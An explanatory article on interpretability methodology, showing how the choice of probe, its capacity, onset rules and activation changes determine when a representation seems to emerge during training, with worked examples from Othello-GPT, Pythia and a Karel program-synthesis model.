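# How the choice of probe affects when a representation seems to appear during training

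## Using probes to date a representation

A probe is a classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a chosen property from the internal activity of a larger neural network, without changing the network. When a probe predicts well, researchers often conclude that the network holds the information, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks), warns that high accuracy may instead reflect the classifier's own power. Most probing studies test whether a finished network holds some piece of information. Fewer studies probe one network many times during training to find when the information appeared. The result is a training step, such as step 5,000, and it depends on the probe as well as the network.

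Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer below, combines them using coefficients called weights, and passes a new list to the layer above. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Training changes the weights slightly at each of many thousands of steps to bring the network's output closer to the right answer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one of those steps, and step 0 is the untrained network, whose weights are random. Anyone with a checkpoint can run the network on any input and record the activations.

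### A board the network never sees

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on transcripts of the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a disc changes colour when an opponent's move sandwiches it. The model, Othello-GPT, predicts a legal next move from only the list of squares played so far. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are filled at the start. The input doesn't include the rules or a picture of the board, and nothing in it shows that C4 is next to B4.

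The world state is the set of facts about the situation behind such a sequence, which the network never receives directly. Here it is whether each square is black, white or empty after the moves so far. One move can flip discs placed much earlier, so the word for a square does not determine its present colour. Finding the colour requires replaying the game, which a short program can do, and this gives the researcher a correct label for every square in every position.

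Othello-GPT has eight layers, each of which produces 512 activations after every move. Probing tests whether a classifier can predict the colour of a square, such as E6, from one layer's 512 activations.

### Linear and multilayer probes

The simplest probe is linear. Li and colleagues wrote theirs as softmax(*Wx*), where *x* is the list of 512 activations and *W* is a table of 512 × 3 weights. The probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each colour, and the softmax function turns the three sums into probabilities. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe, written as softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)), adds an intermediate step. It first computes a number of weighted sums, called hidden units, sets the negative ones to zero (the ReLU function), and then combines the results into three scores. For one square, the linear probe has 1,536 weights to fit, while an MLP with 128 hidden units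 has 65,920.

The expressivity of a family of probes is the set of functions it can represent. Suppose a network encoded a square as black when two of its activations had the same sign, and as white when the signs differed. No weighted sum of the two activations can separate these cases, but a small MLP can.

Capacity, a looser and more practical notion, is how much a probe, as actually trained, can fit by itself, given its form, data, regularisation and input. Two probes with the same formula can differ widely in capacity. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) reduced the number of hidden units from 1,000 to as few as 2 and the training data from about 40,000 sentences to as few as 400. They also tried penalising large weights, randomly dropping units during training (dropout), and stopping training early. Researchers have to choose each of these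 settings before a probe can produce a score.

### From checkpoints to a curve

Dating a representation starts while the network is still training, because researchers can only examine the steps that someone saved. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could not use the OLMo language models to date induction heads, which are components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. These heads form between 64 million and 3 billion tokens (word pieces) into training, but OLMo's first published checkpoint comes at 4 billion. Since much happens early, it makes sense to save checkpoints more often at the start.

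Next, the researcher runs one fixed set of inputs through every checkpoint and stores the activations alongside the labels. The choice of layer at this step can change the shape of the curve. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examined the 1.4-billion-parameter model of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. It found that the gap in probe accuracy between the best layer and the final layer widened steadily over training, to 0.317. A researcher who probed only the final layer would therefore get a different curve for the same network. Ravulapalli and Chadha also discarded one of their older plots because they had chosen the best layer by its score on the test data, which inflates the accuracy at every point on the curve.

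Researchers can also either train a new probe on each checkpoint's activations (a refitted probe) or train a probe on one checkpoint and apply it unchanged to the others (a frozen probe). Ravulapalli and Chadha found that during post-training, the further training that follows a language model's main run, the accuracy of a frozen probe changed differently from that of a refitted one. Researchers who date representations normally refit the probe, since one that fits the final network may fail on an early one just because the early network arranges the same facts differently.

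The researcher scores each probe on held-out examples and plots the scores against training steps. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, expresses such a score as a function of the probe, the network, the data used to train the network and the labelled data used to train the probe. Only the network and the text it has been trained on should vary between steps. The probe's design, training procedure and data have to stay the same, or a rise in the curve could come from changes in them.

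A curve also needs a baseline for comparison. For Othello, this baseline is higher than one in three, because a probe that always answers "empty" is right about 53% of the time. The step-0 baseline, which is the same probe's score on the untrained network, is stricter because even random weights preserve some information about the input that a probe can use.

### Three onset rules

An onset rule converts the curve into a date by picking out one training step, called the onset.

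The simplest rule defines the onset as the first checkpoint whose score reaches a fixed threshold. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, applied this rule to 37 checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, spaced 1,000 steps apart. The study used a linear probe on each of 16 layers and set the threshold at an average accuracy of 0.70 across layers. The onset came at step 1,000 for morally loaded words ("betrayed" versus "greeted"), 2,000 for positive versus negative sentiment, 5,000 for moral meaning that depends on the whole sentence, and 6,000 for grammatical well-formedness.

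These dates are less precise than they look. Step 1,000 is the first checkpoint after step 0, so the true crossing could lie anywhere between them. The onset at step 5,000 comes from an average over four random splits of the probe's examples into training and test sets. Individually, two splits gave 4,000 and two gave 7,000. The curve for loaded words levelled off at 0.96 and the one for sentence-level moral meaning at 0.77, so the 0.70 threshold is 73% of the first plateau and 91% of the second. This difference alone may explain part of the delay between the two dates.

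A second rule sets the onset at the first checkpoint where the probe reaches a fixed share, for instance 95%, of its score at the end of training. This makes curves with different ceilings easier to compare, but the date then depends on when training stopped.

The last of the three methods finds the steepest rise in score per unit of log training time. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, it divides the gain in score by the difference in the logarithm of the step, then picks the pair with the largest quotient. On a logarithmic scale, the interval from step 1,000 to 2,000 counts as much as the interval from 10,000 to 20,000, which suits a process that is fast at first and slow afterwards. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) is a precedent for using this scale, though it used a threshold rule. It measured how well language models predicted each of 611 words at about 200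 different training steps, fitted an S-shaped curve, and recorded the logarithm of the step at which the curve crossed a cut-off.

An invented curve shows how far the rules can drift apart. Suppose one linear probe, refitted at each checkpoint on a two-way task, gives these scores:

| Step | Held-out accuracy | Gain since previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | – |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
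| 2,000 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| 4,000 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| 8,000 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| 32,000 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| 64,000 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

With a threshold of 0.70, the onset is step 4,000. The score rises fastest per unit of log time between steps 4,000 and 8,000, so the onset by this measure is step 8,000 if we report the end of the interval. (This calculation excludes step 0, which has no logarithm. From step 1,000 on, every interval is one doubling, so the steepest rise is simply the largest gain.) If the onset is instead when the score first reaches 95% of its final value, or 0.893, it is step 16,000. These dates differ by up to a factor of four for the same network and probe.

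Small changes to a rule also change the date. A threshold of 0.75 moves the first date to step 8,000. If training had ended at step 16,000, the 95% mark would have been 0.855 and the onset would have been step 8,000 instead of 16,000. Requiring 95% of the improvement over step 0, instead of 95% of the score itself, moves the onset to step 32,000, because guessing on a two-way task already gives more than half of the final score. The steepest rise comes between steps 1,000 and 2,000 if it is measured per step instead of per log step.

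Researchers also use other rules to choose a date. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) dated the arrival of grammatical structure in a language model's attention patterns to the point where the curve bends upward most sharply. That point tends to mark the start of a rise, while the steepest slope marks its middle. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight segments to their curves and used the joint between the first two as the date. None of these rules is wrong, but a date is hard to compare with others unless the rule used to choose it is also reported.

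### How the practice developed

Belinkov traces probing to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to see what grammatical and semantic properties the vectors held. The present sense of the word "probe" owes much to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). Alain and Bengio worked on image recognition and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They insisted that a probe must never influence the network it measures. They also preferred linear probes, partly because fitting one is a convex problem, so a poor score cannot come from the fit getting stuck at a loss above the minimum. Probes with several layers lack that guarantee, and Alain and Bengio thought them premature.

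Their paper probed a small network for handwritten digits at the start and end of training, and the larger Inception v3 at four points over two weeks. Before any training, the digit network's random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. A high score on an early checkpoint therefore means little without the score at step 0 for comparison.

Saphra and Lopez (2018) studied how representations develop during training in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*. They trained a language model on Wikipedia for 50 passes over the data and, after each pass, used SVCCA to compare its activations with those of a separate network trained to predict word categories. SVCCA keeps the directions that carry most of the variation in each set of activations, then measures how strongly the two sets correlate. By this measure, the model learned parts of speech early and the topic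 of an article later. When they instead trained classifiers as probes on the same model's activations, the classifiers' performance stayed nearly flat while the model kept improving, and they judged such classifiers "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics".

That conclusion is based on one kind of classifier, with a ReLU layer, and on measurements that began only after a full pass through 227 million tokens, so they would have missed a fast early rise. The results do show that a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean the network has stopped changing.

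Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, sampled checkpoints from much earlier in training. They retrained RoBERTa, a language model, for a million steps and kept about 62 checkpoints, spaced most closely in the first 12,800 steps. For grammatical properties, they fitted a linear probe at each checkpoint. For facts, common sense and reasoning, they tested the model's own predictions without a probe. They dated onset to the point when a score reached a given share of its best value at any checkpoint. For grammatical information, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training, while most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their best score.

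In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues had also tried MLP probes for the grammatical properties. Even on a RoBERTa with random weights, these scored far higher than linear probes, in some cases close to the highest score overall. A score that starts near its maximum can't rise enough during training to show when a representation appears, so they went back to linear probes.

A probe with too much capacity can learn to compute a property from activations that barely organise it, which makes the representation seem to appear earlier than it does. If the probe isn't expressive enough, it can miss structure that the network already has, and the estimated date is then too late.

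## Why there is no date without a choice of probe

A date can only be too early or too late if there is a true date to compare it with. A probe without limits provides no such date, because it could decode the board from an untrained network just as well as from a fully trained one.

An untrained network usually keeps its input recoverable, which means that different inputs produce different activations. The input also fixes the world state, as the list of moves fixes an Othello board. If both hold, some function turns the activations at step 0 into the colour of E6 without error. A probe that could represent every function, with unlimited data for finding the right one, would score 100% at step 0 and at every later checkpoint, so its curve would be flat, with no onset. Training can only change how much a limited probe gets out of the activations.

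### Total information stays the same

The entropy *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the board *Y* before the activations *Z* are known. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y* | *Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains once they are known, and the mutual information *I*(*Y*; *Z*) is the difference between the two. By the data-processing inequality, no calculation on *Z* can increase the mutual information: *I*(*Y*; *g*(*Z*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*) for every function *g*.

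The activations at step *t*, *Z*ₜ, are a function of the moves *X*, so *I*(*Y*; *Z*ₜ) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*). If different lists of moves always produce different activations, the moves are also a function of the activations, so the reverse inequality holds and the two quantities are equal at every step. In Othello, both equal *H*(*Y*) because the moves completely determine the board. If the input only partly determines a property, such as the grammar of an ambiguous sentence, the shared value is less than *H*(*Y*) but still the same at every checkpoint.

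Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this argument to BERT, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They assumed that no two of these vectors are identical, because there are countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors. Under this assumption, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so they called looking for syntax in the vectors "nonsensical" under this definition of probing.

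The same paper also defended complex probes. A probe's average loss equals the true conditional entropy plus a non-negative term for the probe's own error, so anyone estimating mutual information should use whichever probe predicts best, however complex it is. But Pimentel and colleagues accepted that a perfect probe would reveal facts only about language, not about the representation. Similarly, a perfect probe of Othello-GPT would measure how far the moves determine the board, which is a fact about Othello and isn't tied to any training step.

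They assumed the vectors are unique because it was plausible. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this assumption for decoder-only transformers, the design behind Othello-GPT and most current language models. For any two different inputs, the squared distance between their final activations is a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, because the network's components are. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in it. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two inputs different final activations, so random initial weights do the same with probability one. A step of gradient descent can't flatten a region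 of weights that has volume onto such a thin set, so the result also holds after any finite number of training steps.

Nikolaou and colleagues then looked for exceptions in trained models. They compared the last-position activations of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same in any layer of any model. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations at all positions by running candidate words through the network until one matches. On GPT-2 Small, it reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, in 28 seconds on average. Combining this algorithm with a program that replays Othello moves would give a decoder for the board, and by the theorem it would work on an untrained network. This decoder would be much more complex than a linear probe, since it would contain a copy of the whole network and the rules of the game.

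### Usable information can change

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a kind of information that training can create. Their definition starts with a family of predictors, V, such as all linear probes. Each member turns the activations into probabilities for the possible labels. The conditional V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any member can reach (strictly, the limit that the best members approach):

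*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*) = inf over *f* in V of E[−log *f*[*Z*](*Y*)]

Without the activations, a predictor can only give the same probabilities every time, and the lowest loss is then *H*ᵥ(*Y*). The V-information is the reduction in loss that the activations make possible:

*I*ᵥ(*Z* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Z*)

The probe family V must include functions that ignore the activations, as a linear probe does when its weights are all zero. This keeps V-information from being negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information is the same as mutual information. If V contains only linear functions with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, V-information is the total variance multiplied by *R*², the share of variance explained.

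The data-processing inequality fails for V-information. Xu and colleagues gave the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original text. Someone who can read but can't break codes learns nothing from it until it is decrypted, so decryption creates usable information for that reader. A network's training can do the same for a linear probe. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), a representation that encodes a label in a very nonlinear way may hold a lot of total information but little usable information.

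A refitted probe estimates V-information, or a score closely related to it, at each checkpoint, so the resulting onset depends on both the network and the family of probes. If one family contains another, the larger family's lowest loss can't be higher than the smaller one's. So if the onset is the first checkpoint where the loss falls below a fixed level, the larger family never gives a later date, as long as the researcher finds the best probe in each. For example, an MLP with enough hidden units can represent every linear probe, so under these conditions its onset is no later than the linear one. This order isn't guaranteed if the onset is defined by the steepest rise or by a share of the final score, since both depend on the shape of the whole curve.

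### Two signs and their product

In the earlier example, a network encodes a square's colour by whether two activations, *a* and *b*, have the same sign. If each activation is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the colour is given by their product *ab*, and the dates from a linear probe and an MLP can be far apart.

Logistic regression, the two-way version of the linear probe, computes *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* and converts the result into a probability. Neither sign alone gives any information about the product, and the loss is lowest when all three coefficients are zero. The probe then assigns each state a probability of one half. Its loss is one bit, the same as without the activations, so the V-information is zero and the probe is at chance. (A straight line chosen to maximise accuracy directly could classify three of the four sign combinations correctly. The loss that a researcher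 uses to fit the probe is therefore part of the choice of probe.)

An MLP probe needs only two hidden units, ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(−*a* − *b*), to compute the product *ab*. Their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so subtracting 1 gives the product. This probe is 100% accurate at step 0, and the V-information for its family is the full one bit.

Suppose training gradually adds a third coordinate, equal to *e* times the product plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation *s*. The best linear probe ignores *a* and *b* and predicts the state from the sign of the new coordinate. It is right whenever the noise doesn't reverse that sign, so its accuracy is Φ(*e*/*s*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracy is 69% when *e*/*s* is 0.5, 84% when it is 1 and 98% when it is 2. It reaches 90% at a ratio of 1.28.

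If the ratio grows by 0.1 every 1,000 steps, a linear probe with a 90% threshold puts the onset at about step 12,800. A 70% threshold puts it at about step 5,200, and the MLP puts it at step 0 under either threshold. Each date is correct for the probe and threshold that produced it. The network did begin to represent the product explicitly during training, but only the linear probe's score could reflect that change.

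### Finite data and lossy activations

Researchers have limited data, so even a very flexible probe may do badly at step 0. If the state were the product of 20 signs, a probe that learned each combination of signs separately would have about a million to learn. Pimentel and colleagues ran into the same problem when they compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In theory, BERT's vectors can't hold less information about parts of speech than fastText's. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of eleven languages, by up to 0.13 bits, even though they trained 50 MLPs for each estimate and kept the best. They attributed this to the finite training set.

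A flexible probe can show an onset when data are finite, but only because the data limit what the probe can learn. The date then depends on the number of labelled examples, and a larger set could move it earlier without any change in the network. Restricting the family of probes makes the estimate of V-information more reliable. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the gap between estimated and true V-information, and this bound is larger for richer families. It typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many.

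Another objection is that some activations do lose part of the input. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't cover coarse rounding or networks with non-smooth functions such as ReLU. Two words with the same input vector would also be impossible to tell apart. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions (different inputs producing the same activations) in Llama 3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a modest number, mostly in the deeper layers. In Othello, many games reach the same position through different orders of moves, and a collision between two such games loses no information about the board.

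If an untrained network merged inputs with different world states and training later separated them, total information would rise and even an unlimited probe would have an onset. The first premise includes "usually" to allow for this case. For ordinary transformers, a more common problem is that the activations differ too little to be useful. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair of prompts that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Both distances are enough for the theorem, but a probe with limited data or a penalty on large weights could hardly use the smaller one.

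### Taking the probe from the network

The network's architecture might determine which probe to use. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, proposed that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component that takes the activations as input. A linear probe on the last layer meets this condition, since a language model usually computes its output with a linear map followed by a softmax.

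They tested the idea on attention heads, the components through which a transformer combines information from different words. A head multiplies each word's vector by two matrices, called the key and the query, and uses the results to set how much weight one word gives another. The probe had the same form but newly initialised matrices, and they trained it to put high weight on pairs of words linked in the sentence's syntax tree. In BERT's best layer, it extracted 28.0 of an estimated 31.2 bits about the tree. An untrained network of the same design gave no comparable result. When they forced the two matrices to be equal, as some earlier probes in effect had, the best score for English fell to 23 bits.

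This would replace an arbitrary family of probes with a meaningful one, and the onset would be the step at which a given component could first use the information. But a transformer has several kinds of component, and they may give different dates. Each layer also contains an MLP, which could compute the product of two signs as easily as the MLP probe did. A researcher who models the probe on that MLP gets the strong probe's date again.

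The principle also concerns what a component could do, whether or not it does it. When Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own trained heads instead of new ones, no head produced weights that closely resembled syntax trees, though the heads might do so jointly. The date would therefore mark when a component could first use the information, even though the network may never have used it.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *DIRECTPROBE*, tried to avoid classifiers. Their method merges neighbouring points with the same label into clusters, provided that clusters with different labels don't overlap. If there are as many clusters as labels, straight boundaries can separate the training data. When the labels were 17 parts of speech, four of five sets of word vectors gave 17 clusters. The fifth, from RoBERTa-large, gave 1,487, although a linear classifier fitted 99.97% of its training examples. A count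 this sensitive to a few points would be a risky basis for a date. The method also still uses straight boundaries as the standard, so it doesn't avoid the choice of probe.

### How capacity drifts between checkpoints

Fixing a probe's family and settings doesn't keep its capacity constant during training, because what the probe can fit also depends on the activations it receives, and these change.

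The number of examples matters in relation to the number of dimensions. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, with no accidental alignments and a boundary through the origin, the number of two-way labellings is

*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [C(*N*−1, 0) + C(*N*−1, 1) + … + C(*N*−1, *d*−1)]

where C(*n*, *k*) on the right is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. There are 2ᴺ labellings in total. A linear classifier can reproduce all of them if *N* is at most *d*, exactly half if *N* is 2*d*, and almost none if *N* is much larger than that. The change is abrupt. With 160 points, the share is about 6% in 70 dimensions, 50% in 80 and 94% in 90. A constant term in the probe counts as one more dimension.

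The linear probes in Billa (2026), *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, had so few training examples relative to the number of dimensions that they could fit almost any labels. The study trained small transformers on eight tasks, such as addition, sorting and parity (whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones). At each checkpoint, it fitted a logistic regression to the final layer's activations to predict the correct next token of the answer. The activations had between 128 and 768 dimensions, and the probes used 200 examples per task, 160 of them for training, though answers of several tokens may have supplied more points. With 160 points and 128 dimensions, a linear probe can reproduce practically any two-way labelling, so a good fit to the training data is not evidence that the activations encode the answer. Many other studies are at the opposite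 extreme. For example, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, described their linear probes as underfitting because they had few features and large training sets.

Billa tested the probes on the remaining examples. At the last checkpoint before a model could do a task at least half the time, the probes scored between 0.70 and 0.99, and Billa concluded that the activations contained the answer before the model could produce it. But the probes' scores aren't directly comparable to the models', because a model had to get the whole answer right, while a probe got credit for each correct token. If a probe predicts each of five digits correctly 81% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 35% of the time.

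Parity shows the problem most clearly. The models spelled the answer, ODD or EVEN, one letter at a time. If the probe's score covers every letter, guessing the first letter at random and then completing the word would score 0.86, and the parity scores were between 0.87 and 0.94. If the score covers only the first letter, memorization can inflate it, because six bits have 64 combinations and 200 examples must include repeats. With random sampling, about 92% of the test items would also appear in the training set, and a lookup table that guessed the rest would score 0.96.

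One of the scores comes from an untrained network. The 25-million-parameter model could compare two-digit numbers by step 100, and its last checkpoint before that was step 0, where the probe scored 0.97. Billa attributes such scores to the probe's own capacity. The improvement in scores during training is better evidence. For addition, multiplication and sorting in the smallest model, scores improved 3 to 11 times more in the deeper layer than in the shallower one.

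But the activations also changed shape the most in the deeper layers. Billa measured this with RankMe, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy. RankMe takes the singular values of the table of activations, which describe the spread along each independent direction, divides each by their sum to get σᵢ, and computes exp(−Σ σᵢ log σᵢ). If the activations spread equally in *k* directions and not at all in the others, RankMe is *k*. In the first 200 to 1,000 steps it fell sharply for every task, down to about 2 for modular arithmetic, and then recovered. In the Pythia language models it fell by 50 to 90% from its value at step 0 by steps 32 to 256, then partly recovered.

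An unpenalised probe can still use directions with little spread by giving them very large weights. A probe with a penalty, or with a limited number of fitting steps, mostly can't. Its capacity therefore falls when the activations collapse and returns when they spread out again, even though it has 128 inputs throughout. This alone could cause part of any rise in the score during the recovery. Billa's results don't show how much, because the change in rank and the improvement in the probes happened in the same layers.

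The size of the activations has a similar effect. Researchers often limit a probe by adding λ‖*w*‖² to the loss, which discourages large weights *w*. If the activations double in size but keep the same arrangement, weights half as large give the same predictions with a quarter of the penalty. Activation size also affects probes trained for a fixed number of gradient steps, because doubling the activations makes each step change the predictions four times as much. In the two-sign example, multiplying every activation by the same number leaves *e*/*s* and the V-information of unpenalised linear probes unchanged, but it can change a penalised probe's loss and move a date based on that loss.

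Rescaling all the activations to a common size at each checkpoint removes this effect. Rescaling each dimension separately also magnifies the dimensions that hardly vary, which can raise the effective rank. Another option is to use validation data to choose the penalty at each checkpoint, which keeps the selection procedure fixed but lets the penalty vary.

Scores can also differ even when the activations are the same. Zhou and Srikumar trained the same classifier several times to predict the meaning of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by up to about 8 percentage points. Most of the gains between neighbouring checkpoints in the previous section's invented curve are smaller than that, so one fit per checkpoint may not be enough to locate a threshold crossing.

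### When the probe includes part of the network

A probe can have far more capacity than its name suggests. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) studied whether language models learn who did what to whom without being taught it directly. They trained four models on Wikipedia articles, froze their transformer layers, and trained what they called a linear probe to find the part of a sentence that answers a question such as "Who took a walk?"

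The linear part consists of two weight vectors that mark the start and end of the answer, with 256 weights in total in the smallest model. But the researchers also trained the token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the network's input, which added about 4 million weights. They trained these because the separator between question and sentence had never been used that way in the models' earlier training.

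With this probe, the trained models scored 12 to 19 points higher than networks with random transformer layers, on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. Griffiths and Musolesi then repeated the test with every embedding frozen except the separator's. The advantage fell to −0.5, 0.5, 2.7 and 3.6 points, in order of increasing model size, and only the last two differed reliably from zero. They concluded that the first probe had combined what the transformer layers already encoded with what the embeddings learned during probing.

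The problem would be worse when dating a representation. The trainable embeddings come before the frozen layers, so those layers are part of the function the researcher fits. The frozen layers differ at each checkpoint, so each checkpoint would give a different family of probes, even with the same number of trainable weights. For their curves over training, Griffiths and Musolesi used separate probes on each layer at every fifth epoch. The scores levelled off within the first 10 to 20 epochs. This dates the information only for those probes, not for the one with trainable embeddings.

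### What held-out testing can and can't catch

Held-out testing is good at exposing probes that have memorised individual examples. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports on 1,272 MLP probes with 1,024 hidden units each. Of these, 591 appeared to succeed on their training data, ranking the correct answer in the top ten at least 95% of the time. On new examples, 426 of the 591 (72%) did so less than 10% of the time, and the other 165 did so at least half the time.

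The test is weaker when the same inputs appear on both sides of the split, as they must have in a random split of Billa's parity examples. Splitting by distinct input instead of by example solves that, but not the problem of comparing probes that differ in how easy they are to fit. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) used artificial labels constructed so that a model's activations carried no information about them beyond what its outputs carried. Adding the activations still improved the results in some held-out comparisons.

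Held-out testing also can't detect when a probe has learned a general rule itself. The MLP with two hidden units combines *a* and *b* correctly in every new example, so it passes any such test on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the representation encodes structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues replied in their information-theoretic paper that the two do not differ in terms of mutual information. The difference matters for dating a representation, because a probe that learns the task itself can score as well at step 0 as at the end of training.

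## How a strong probe gives a date that is too early

A probe can learn a task by itself at any point in the model's training, not only at step 0. Jin and Rinard (2024) ran into this problem in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* while studying when a language model starts to keep track of a robot, and devised a control for it.

The robot comes from Karel, a programming language for beginners. It stands on an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles and markers, and obeys five commands: move, turnRight, turnLeft, putMarker and pickMarker. Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands, without loops or conditions, and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text listed the five starting grids with their results, followed by the program. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer on these texts to predict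 the next token. By the end of training, when given five new pairs of grids, it wrote a program that produced all five results 92.4% of the time.

The texts show the grid only before and after a whole program. The world state here is the robot's situation after each command.

Jin and Rinard took a snapshot of the model every 4,000 steps, or about 5% of training. They had it write programs by always choosing its most probable command, and averaged its activations across layers into 1,024 numbers per command. They ran each unfinished program on the starting grids to get the labels: the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started, and whether it faced an obstacle. At each snapshot they refitted a linear probe, an MLP with one hidden layer of 256 units, and an MLP with a second hidden layer of 1,024 units. They called the geometric mean of the accuracies on the three properties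 "semantic content".

### High scores from a model that writes one program

In the first half of training, which Jin and Rinard call babbling, the model wrote very repetitive programs, and only about 10% were correct. In the third quarter the programs became much more varied, but the share of correct ones rose only to 25%. In the last quarter the correct share climbed above 90%.

The probes' scores did not follow this order. They were high and very noisy during babbling, reached their lowest point in the middle phase, and then rose steadily until the end. The early scores were high because the labels were easy to predict. About 20% of the way through training, the model answered every specification with the same program, pickMarker nine times. This command never moves or turns the robot, so the robot's position relative to the start is always zero, and a probe can predict it perfectly without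 using the activations. The direction and the obstacle also stay as they were in the starting grid. A probe can therefore score well on such programs even if the network represents nothing about what the commands do.

A threshold rule could put the onset in this phase, when nine programs in ten were wrong. A rule that picks the steepest rise per unit of log time is less likely to make this error. The snapshots are evenly spaced in steps, so later intervals are shorter in log time, and the same gain counts about 13 times as much between steps 72,000 and 76,000 as between steps 4,000 and 8,000. That also makes the rule more sensitive to noise at the end of training.

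### Changing what the commands mean

Later scores are open to doubt too, because the activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of the commands so far. A strong probe could learn to execute that list, since its training labels give the right answer after every command. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Their test relies on the fact that a bare list of commands is equally compatible with different meanings, so a probe that can learn to execute it under the real meanings should do about as well under others.

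They kept the programs and the stored activations and changed only what the commands mean. In the "flip" version, turnLeft and turnRight swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command changes: pickMarker and turnLeft turn the robot right, putMarker and move turn it left, and turnRight moves it forward. They ran the same programs from the same starting grids under the new meanings, which gave new positions, directions and obstacles. Then they fitted a new probe of the same form to predict these from the old activations, and subtracted its score from the original probe's. Random labels would not have worked here, because they destroy the step-by-step structure that a probe needs to execute a program.

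For example, suppose a robot faces north on open ground and the program is turnRight, move. Under the original meanings, the robot ends one square east, facing east. Under flip, it ends one square west, facing west. Under the adversarial meanings, it moves one square north, then turns west.

These are the scores at the end of training, in per cent, for the state after the command the model is about to write. Jin and Rinard computed the gaps before rounding.

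| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial | Gap to flip | Gap to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| One-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Two-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |

The scores for the altered meanings were all lower than those for the original meanings. For all three probes, the gap between the original and flip scores grew with the share of correct programs over the second half of training. Jin and Rinard concluded that the network itself represents the robot's state, at least in part.

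But the probes themselves clearly account for much of these scores. Nothing in training would have led the network to represent the adversarial states, yet the two-layer MLP scored 76.1 on them, well above the linear probe's 63.2 on the real ones. For the state two commands earlier, the two-layer MLP scored 85.4 with the original meanings and 83.1 with the adversarial ones. With a threshold of 70, this probe would give an onset for a language the network was never trained on.

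### What the subtraction removes

Subtracting the flip score removes the early signal. The remaining gap is close to zero during babbling and becomes clearly positive only around the last phase, so the corrected onset is roughly three-quarters of the way through training.

The control guarantees part of this result. Flip changes the meaning of only the two turning commands, so a program without turns leads to the same states under both meanings. When the model wrote nothing but pickMarker, the two probes had identical labels, and the gap had to be zero whatever the activations contained. The subtraction removes the false onset at that snapshot, but it would also have removed a real one, so a corrected date can't come before the model starts to write programs with turns.

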